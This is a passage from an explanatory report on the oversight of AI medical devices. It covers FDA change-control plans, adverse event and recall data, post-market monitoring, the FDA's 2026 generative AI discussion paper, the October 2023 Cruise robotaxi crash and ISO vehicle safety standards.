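When a maker has a pre-approved plan, the FDA expects it to monitor its device, but lets it explain why it does not need a specific programme for measuring performance in use. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 goes further and discusses monitoring for data drift. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the FDA also asked for public comment on what should trigger action and how makers should respond, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. Binding rules on triggers and responses would do more to address distribution shift than wider use of pre-approved plans.

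### The same update in the European Union

A maker that sells a device in the United States and the EU may have to follow two procedures when it retrains the model. In the United States, a maker with an authorised plan can test the new version and release it. In the EU, if a notified body has approved the device's design, that body must also approve planned changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions for use. It decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

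As in the United States, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change matters. But notified bodies must audit manufacturers' quality systems at least once a year, so an outside assessor can regularly question changes that the manufacturer classed as minor. An audit may still miss an update, especially if the manufacturer releases many.

European makers have less certainty about changes they plan in advance. MDCG says these do not count as changes to the certified device, but this is only guidance, and the device regulation has no equivalent of section 515C. Until the Commission's proposal to add one becomes law, a cautious maker might release an update in the United States while European hospitals wait for approval. The delay would protect European patients from a harmful update, but it would also prolong their exposure to any dangerous fault the update corrected.

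The US and EU systems may move closer together. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes both, finalised non-binding principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, along with the main elements a plan should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. If the EU adopts plans and keeps its annual audits, assessors could check whether updates made under a plan met its terms, and compare the current version with the original.

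## Recalls and adverse event reports of AI devices in the United States

Makers test a model before clearance, and again before they release an update under a pre-approved plan. Once doctors are using the model, the FDA learns about faults largely from adverse event reports and recalls. Both work best when a device fails visibly, such as when a scanner will not start.

### How a report reaches the FDA

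A maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Federal rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including the claims on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended. The maker normally has 30 days to report, and information from any source can trigger the duty, according to the FDA's *Attachment C*, a summary of the reporting rules.

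Hospitals have lighter reporting duties. They must report a suspected death to both the FDA and the maker, but a serious injury only to the maker, if they know who that is. They don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report anything, though anyone may report voluntarily.

An adverse event report classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It has fields for the date, the location and the reporter's occupation, and a space to describe what happened. The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives over two million reports a year, but warns that they cannot be used to determine how often a problem occurs, because people under-report and nobody records how often each device is used.

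In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database of adverse event reports for all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the replacement for MAUDE. It should make reports public sooner and easier to search. But the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the duties to report have not changed. The kinds of faults that went unreported before will therefore still go unreported.

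### Failures that produce no report

A missed diagnosis leads to a report only if several people act. Suppose software that sorts scans by urgency fails to flag a small bleed in the brain, and the radiologist misses it too. Someone has to discover the bleed, suspect the software as well as the radiologist, and tell the maker. If each step happens half the time, the maker learns of one miss in eight.

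Some errors are not clearly malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the model may still have been right, because it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, chance cannot explain the result. If the estimates were correct, about 80 would have it, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. No single patient's record would reveal this fault, which is obvious only across the group.

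Distribution shift is also hard to report. Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE has no way to record it, since a change in the patients a model is used on is not an adverse event. This is slightly too strong, because a maker that learned its model's sensitivity had fallen well below the figure on the label would arguably have a malfunction to report, provided that the extra missed cases could seriously harm patients. But the FDA generally does not require makers of cleared devices to measure performance in use, and a maker that never does so may have nothing to report.

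Researchers usually find such declines by comparing predictions with outcomes. For example, *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model whose alarms became less reliable over time. The model was used across the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for veterans.

Staff may also stop paying attention to software that doesn't help them, as some did with Epic's sepsis alerts. Babic and colleagues point out that people don't normally think to report an unhelpful product.

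### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and linked them to 943 adverse event reports. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Two products accounted for 594 reports (63%): a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. Their breakdown does not support this, because the four product codes with the most reports account for only 82%.

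*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no adverse event reports for 655 of 691 AI devices. Some of the 655 may be safe, but others may have few users or faults that nobody has noticed.

A device with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Many of the glucose monitor reports involved user errors, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths were of people who used the monitor, but one report describes the death as unrelated to it and the other does not indicate that it was involved. HeartFlow's analysis of one patient's heart wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

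The microbe system is more relevant to machine learning. Most reports about it concerned misidentified organisms, and many of these errors seem to have come from gaps in the library of known profiles that it compares samples with. This resembles a distribution shift, because some samples contain organisms that the library does not cover well. So MAUDE can include reports of this kind of failure, probably because a laboratory can check the system's identifications by other means.

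The reports also leave out details investigators need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, so nobody can use the database to check whether a model fails at particular hospitals. The date was also missing from 32% of them, so nobody can tell whether those faults began with an update. Reports on other devices have similar gaps, but fewer of them.

### What the recall studies found

Makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) by November 2024, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). These devices had 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it affected. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or lost functions.

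About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is partly misleading, because many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated the risk of a first recall at 3.4% in the first year and about 1.6 percentage points a year over the next two. Recalls therefore seem to be more common in the first year, which suggests that testing before clearance missed faults that soon appeared in use.

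Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A newer study gives reason to doubt that the missing validation was the main cause. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them.

| | Devices | Recalled |
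|---|---|---|
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software and hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical study available | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on studies | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Hardware made a bigger difference to the chance of recall than clinical evidence did. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their result may partly reflect scanners and other equipment that have more parts that can fail and often reach the market without a clinical study. Ren and colleagues, who did adjust for it, estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the data are compatible with no difference.

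Recalls often start without a public report. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 had no matching report in MAUDE. The researchers matched reports by maker and device name, so they may have missed some, but *Benefit-Risk Reporting* gives a similar proportion, 26 of 40. Makers probably found many of these faults through their own testing or complaints they did not have to report.

### Ordinary software faults and machine learning faults

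Most recalls of AI devices seem to have little to do with machine learning. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software, but its examples are mostly ordinary programming faults, such as flipped images, lost data and a program that could open the wrong patient's scan. Other recalls involved a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. The example closest to a machine learning fault is a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment, though the cause could have been something simpler, such as a badly chosen threshold.

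The standard categories make it hard to separate conventional software faults from machine learning faults. Ren and colleagues used an international coding system whose main software category includes both conventional programs and AI. A software bug that flips an image and a model that has learned to recognise the hospital could both be coded there or as incorrect output.

A device is also easier to recall for an ordinary software fault than for a drop in a model's accuracy. An engineer can reproduce a flipped image, find the code responsible and show that the correction works. A model that misses 15% of tumours instead of 10% has no faulty line of code, and any one of those misses might also have happened at the lower rate. To justify a recall, the maker would first have to measure the error rate in use and decide how large an increase makes the product defective.

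A maker may also correct a model without calling the correction a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count such updates. There could be many, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. Many of those updates will have added features or fixed trivial faults, but the recall figures cannot show how many corrected a model that had become less accurate.

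Recalls are good evidence that makers find and fix some serious faults in AI products, but a low recall rate doesn't reliably show that the models work well, especially for software-only products.

### New efforts to monitor devices in hospitals

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It did not intend the request to set new expectations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The American Hospital Association replied on the last day for comments, on behalf of nearly 5,000 members, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA is also working with the University of Maryland on ways to track changes in performance. The university's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes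 a lack of standardised tools and data sets for this.

In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors (ECRI, 2026). The network also accepts near misses and reports about AI tools in general, so staff could use it for unreviewed software like Epic's sepsis model. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, ECRI had surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance, and nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. This suggests that there are errors to report, but reporting is voluntary and depends on someone noticing the errors.

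The FDA has also hired ECRI to look for problems more actively. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), hospitals across the United States will be invited to join an advisory group and provide 12 months of data from their use of the devices. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory. The results will go on a public website with a dashboard for regulators, makers and hospitals.

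ECRI was still looking for hospitals in November. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names when he described the project at a conference, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The dashboard has no announced date.

A contract between the FDA and ECRI cannot require makers or hospitals to act on the results. It could still have legal consequences, because a maker's duty to report applies wherever the information comes from. If the dashboard showed that a device may have contributed to serious injuries, its maker could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. If it showed a moderate loss of accuracy with no known injuries, the duty to report would be less clear, and the maker could argue that the loss was not a malfunction.

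Hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better data than others, so their results may be better than average. Twelve months would be enough to detect a sudden shift but could miss a decline that takes several years.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay

Hospitals can argue that makers should do most of the monitoring. A maker earns money from the product, knows when it has changed the model, and can compare results across its customers, while a small hospital may not employ anyone who can analyse a model's errors.

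Makers can reply that hospitals control much of what affects a device's performance. Hospitals choose the thresholds, change their scanners and decide how staff respond to alerts. They also hold the later diagnoses that show whether the model was right, though the maker may not be able to see them.

Whether monitoring can detect a drop in performance also depends on the number of patients. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a model on 100 patients a year who have the disease, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% everywhere. At one hospital, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. Across all 20, it is about 0.7 points, so the drop is clear. But if sensitivity falls at only one hospital, the combined figure drops by just 0.25 points, which is too little to notice. Monitoring therefore needs data from many hospitals as well as separate results for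 each.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers should report to the FDA every quarter on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which customers use the device. These reports would fill some of the gaps in MAUDE, but they acknowledge that a device's patients can change without the maker's knowledge. Hospitals would have to supply some of the information.

Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to switch it off. He doubts that a doctor's brief look at each X-ray is much of a safeguard unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals would have to do this work even if manufacturers monitored the tools, because only a hospital can stop using a tool on its patients the same day.

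The FDA is paying for ECRI's project, but public money may not cover continuous monitoring of more than 1,600 devices. The FDA's special controls already make the makers of sepsis tools responsible for monitoring their performance. Extending that duty to other devices would probably raise prices, so hospitals would still bear some of the cost. But it would require makers to measure how well their models work in use, which the law does not currently require of most of them.

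## Generative AI devices and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The sepsis and X-ray models in the earlier sections produce a score or a flag, which a maker can compare with the right answer. A generative AI device writes text or speaks in reply to whatever its user asks. That makes it harder to define what the device is for, test it, review changes to it and notice its errors. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices.

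### Why open-ended text is hard to test

The FDA clears a device for an intended use, and the maker tests it for that use. But a chatbot cleared to explain blood test results might also suggest a new insulin dose if a patient asked, because its training data covered insulin. This is emergent behaviour, since the maker neither claimed nor tested this ability. A conversation can also drift from general information to instructions even if no single reply looks out of place.

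The maker cannot test every conversation. If a patient could reply in five ways at each of ten turns, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible conversations. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. If it answers a question dangerously one time in 50, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

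Under the rule of three, 300 test conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. At that rate, a product that handles a million conversations a year would fail about 10,000 times. The maker would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show a rate below one in 10,000, and someone would have to judge each of them.

Many device makers also build on another company's foundation model, so they may know little about how it was trained, and that company can update it without telling them.

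### A failure that appeared only with real users

A language model can do well on medical questions and still be of little help to the people who use it. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) found this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

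Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. These participants often left out important details and did not always pick up the model's correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and the chatbots were general-purpose products, not medical devices. But the main problem was not a lack of medical knowledge, so a maker could not rule out the same failure just by showing that a newer model scores higher on medical questions.

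### What the FDA has authorised

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and none that is a generative AI device. However, in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan that the patient's doctor has set.

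The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. The only differences from the predicate it lists are the types of insulin each product supports and UpDoc's plan for future changes. It marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and a usability study. The agency seems to have treated UpDoc as an insulin calculator with a conversational interface, which would explain why the government does not count it as generative.

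UpDoc's design is sensible, because the language model cannot make up a dose. But patients can report their blood glucose by voice, and if the software recorded 115 as 150, the algorithm would use the wrong number. The usability study would probably have caught such an error if it were common, but could easily have missed a rare one. The pre-approved changes include new languages and new ways to enter data, but not replacing the language model, so the maker would decide whether that needed a new submission.

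Other generative products are on their way to market. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools that draft chest X-ray reports and to one that analyses pathology images. The designation gives makers faster and closer contact with reviewers. The agency has also let companies with generative products join a pilot called TEMPO, where they collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

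### Health chatbots outside device law

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not currently fall under the FDA's oversight, even though people ask them medical questions. American law defines a device by its intended medical purpose, and a company that sells a general assistant can say that the assistant has no such purpose. The exemption for clinical decision support covers only software for health professionals, so it is not the reason these chatbots fall outside the FDA's oversight.

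Some health products fall outside the definition too. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness advice to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said it did not need to submit the feature for review. Tools that write clinical notes or coordinate care may also fall outside the definition. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

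The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed the problem in November 2025 at a meeting on digital mental health devices. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Agnew also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. Companies have an incentive to avoid medical claims, because a company that makes a narrow claim and tests it faces review, while one that makes no claim can reach far more patients without review.

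### The status of the discussion paper

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions and a comment deadline of 19 October. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. It leaves open whether it already has the legal powers for the approaches it discusses. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, argues that the ideas for testing devices before sale appear to fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring them after sale may need new powers.

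The paper follows the advisory committee's first meeting, held in November 2024 on generative AI. Members debated whether the FDA, makers or health systems should be accountable for these devices, according to RAPS.

The FDA plans to issue draft guidance in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Final guidance could take much longer. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue the main guidance until years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions and authorised the first change control plans in 2020. Decisions like the one on UpDoc may set policy for generative devices in the same way.

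### Two axes of risk

The paper would place each function of a device on two axes. The first runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers get clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although both only provide information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

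The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also look at how a whole conversation might develop, which addresses drift. For tools that tell people when to seek care, it considers both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would frighten patients and waste hospitals' time.

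The axes do not yet determine what a device maker must do. Covington notes that the paper does not match them to existing device classes or specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The paper also does not define which generative functions are devices.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, who also cannot be tested on every patient they might meet. A maker would start with benchmarking, a large set of standard tests outside the clinic. The paper lists ten elements to choose from, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its scope, indicates when it is uncertain and works equally well for people with different accents. The tests would cover the final product, because its instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves.

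Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises several weaknesses in public benchmarks. For example, the questions may have been in the model's training data or may not represent real patients. Another language model could grade the answers, but it would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer.

The next step is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods. Only some of them would reveal the kind of failure that Bean and colleagues found.

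| Method | What happens | Does anyone act on the device's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a real clinic, but its outputs do not affect care | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | In a simulation |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases | Depends on the study |
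| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the device | Yes |

The FDA might not require a prospective study in every case. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts reports for radiologists, who can compare the draft with the image. But for a chatbot that advises patients, retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would miss failures in how people describe their symptoms and use the answers. Testing with actors playing patients would be better, but they might describe symptoms more clearly than a worried patient would.

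Lenz's more basic objection is that the discussion paper does not explain how to write a specification for a device with such varied outputs. A maker normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential proposal is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring once it is on sale. A maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though those systems would need evaluation too.

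Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, which would help its clients. It argues that a study done before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can also find failures that nobody thought to test for, which matters a lot for emergent behaviour.

The drawback is that patients are exposed to failures while the evidence comes in. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 test conversations without a failure. Suppose one passes and then handles 10,000 conversations a day, and clinicians review a random 1,000 each month. In the first month they would see about ten failures, enough to reveal the problem, but about 3,000 would have occurred. That may be acceptable if the failures are confusing explanations, but not if they are missed heart attacks.

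Exchanging lighter review for monitoring also requires that makers can't neglect the monitoring, and the FDA may need new powers to enforce this. Lenz says the agency has offered a similar exchange in guidance before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. If the FDA relaxed its review before it got those powers, patients would have less protection in the meantime. It would be safer to start by making monitoring a binding condition of each authorisation, with a failure rate at which the maker must withdraw the device.

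### When another company changes the model

The developer of a foundation model can change a medical device built on it, even when another company makes the device. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and which changes should need its approval in advance. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health law firm Hall Render, notes that a change control plan must specify changes in advance, which is hard to do for generative systems.

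A maker could rerun its benchmarks every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Suppose it runs 300 new test conversations a night, and 2%, or six, normally fail. If it investigates whenever 11 or more fail, chance alone would cause a false alarm about one night in 25. If an update doubled the failure rate, the count would reach 11 on about two nights in three, so the maker would probably notice the problem within days.

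This test could miss a narrower fault. If the update raised the failure rate from 2% to 50% on a topic that makes up 1% of conversations, the expected number of failures would rise only from 6 to about 7.4, so the maker would need separate tests for the most dangerous topics. A better protection is a contract that keeps the device on a fixed version of the model until the maker has tested the next, although the developer may eventually stop supporting the old version.

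The FDA suggests voluntary master files to give reviewers more information. A model developer would send the agency confidential details, such as the sources of the training data, the model's known failures and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

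This would spare makers from guessing at facts that only the developer has. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices may be a small part of their business. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring written agreements between suppliers and makers.

### Agents

In the paper, the FDA asks separately about agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks and can use other software. An agent might read a patient's results, order another test and then change a prescription. Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about one task in ten will contain an error.

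The FDA asks whether this calls for extra evaluation, and how the degree of human oversight should affect the standard a device must meet. Its draft list of skills to test includes recognising when a tool has returned an error and stopping for human approval before taking an action that cannot be undone. These checkpoints would limit the harm from an early mistake if the person approving the action has the time and information to judge it.

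### The dispute in the comments

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors argue that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

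Business groups are more worried about new burdens. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide what evidence a maker needs, but not as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, so that similar devices get similar treatment, and for tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". Both requests are reasonable, since a device that explains test results well may be poor at judging emergencies.

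The Chamber also objects to treating devices as riskier just because patients use them. It argues that a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is true, but patients are often less able than doctors to recognise a wrong answer. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives some support for extra caution, though it did not test doctors with the same chatbots.

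Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots should get more oversight whether or not companies market them for health, which would take the FDA beyond the products in the paper. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and said that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in Owens's experience they don't always do.

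Similar disagreements go back to the 2024 committee meeting. Afterwards, the device trade association AdvaMed said the FDA already had sufficient tools to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed's position is stronger for review before sale than for monitoring or for changes made by a model's developer, because the FDA can already ask for more evidence before a device is sold. Making device makers responsible for those changes would give them a strong reason to insist on notice of updates, but a small maker may struggle to get a large AI company to agree.

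## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the ISO standards for vehicle AI

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Investigators found no failed part or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Of the three relevant ISO standards, the oldest, ISO 26262, covers faults, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also cover systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation.

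### The collision

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis (Cruise, 2024). The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

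The timeline below draws on Exponent's analysis and on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent reading of that analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
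| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car's software correctly tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. A deep learning model predicted where each would go, and the planning software checked whether either path would cross the car's own, but not whether the two might hit each other. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened.

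After the first collision, the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead, though it did not reliably recognise it as a person.

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. It accelerated because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Accelerating may also have broken a California rule on taking care around pedestrians in crosswalks.

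### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two collisions. Drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from the Cruise car's speed takes just over another second.

Exponent also wrote that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car would have stopped in time if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Software that braked as soon as the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. If it had waited until she landed in the car's lane, it would have had to respond instantly to avoid her, but even a slightly delayed response might have reduced her injuries.

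Koopman recommends assuming that the published reports portray Cruise as favourably as possible, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust. That makes the calculation more persuasive, because it supports a conclusion that is worse for the company.

### Why the car drove on

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. The software got the location of the impact wrong, which affected its choice. It also failed to recognise the pedestrian, but this did not affect the choice because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

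The software worked out the location of the impact using tracking data from just before it happened. By then the pedestrian was so close and low that the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors (lidars). They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to pull over to the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there even after a side impact. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

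A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The dragging ended when a malfunction monitor detected that her body was making the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before moving. Cruise's remote staff could have checked, but the car was already pulling over when they connected. *Anatomy*'s companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging.

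A car that stops and waits can block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced public criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets. But a short wait is a minor drawback when the car may have hit a person, especially if remote staff can connect within seconds.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the recall of collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise reported that with the new version, the car would have remained stationary after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise or General Motors owned every car, so Cruise could update the whole fleet before driverless service resumed. Makers of privately owned cars often cannot do this.

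The recall covered only what the car did after a collision. It did not cover the software failing to anticipate the first collision, losing track of the pedestrian, or accelerating while she was in the car's lane.

Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had gone out of business. NHTSA never published an answer to that question.

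Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they first briefed state and federal regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

### ISO 26262 and faults

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. A maker starts by imagining a malfunction, such as the steering turning by itself, and rates the resulting hazard on three scales:

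- severity (S), from 0 for no injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive
- exposure (E), from 1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous
- controllability (C), from 0 to 3, for how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm

Together these determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the engineering must be. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them up:

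S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

A total of 6 or less gives a rating of "quality management" (QM), which means that the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

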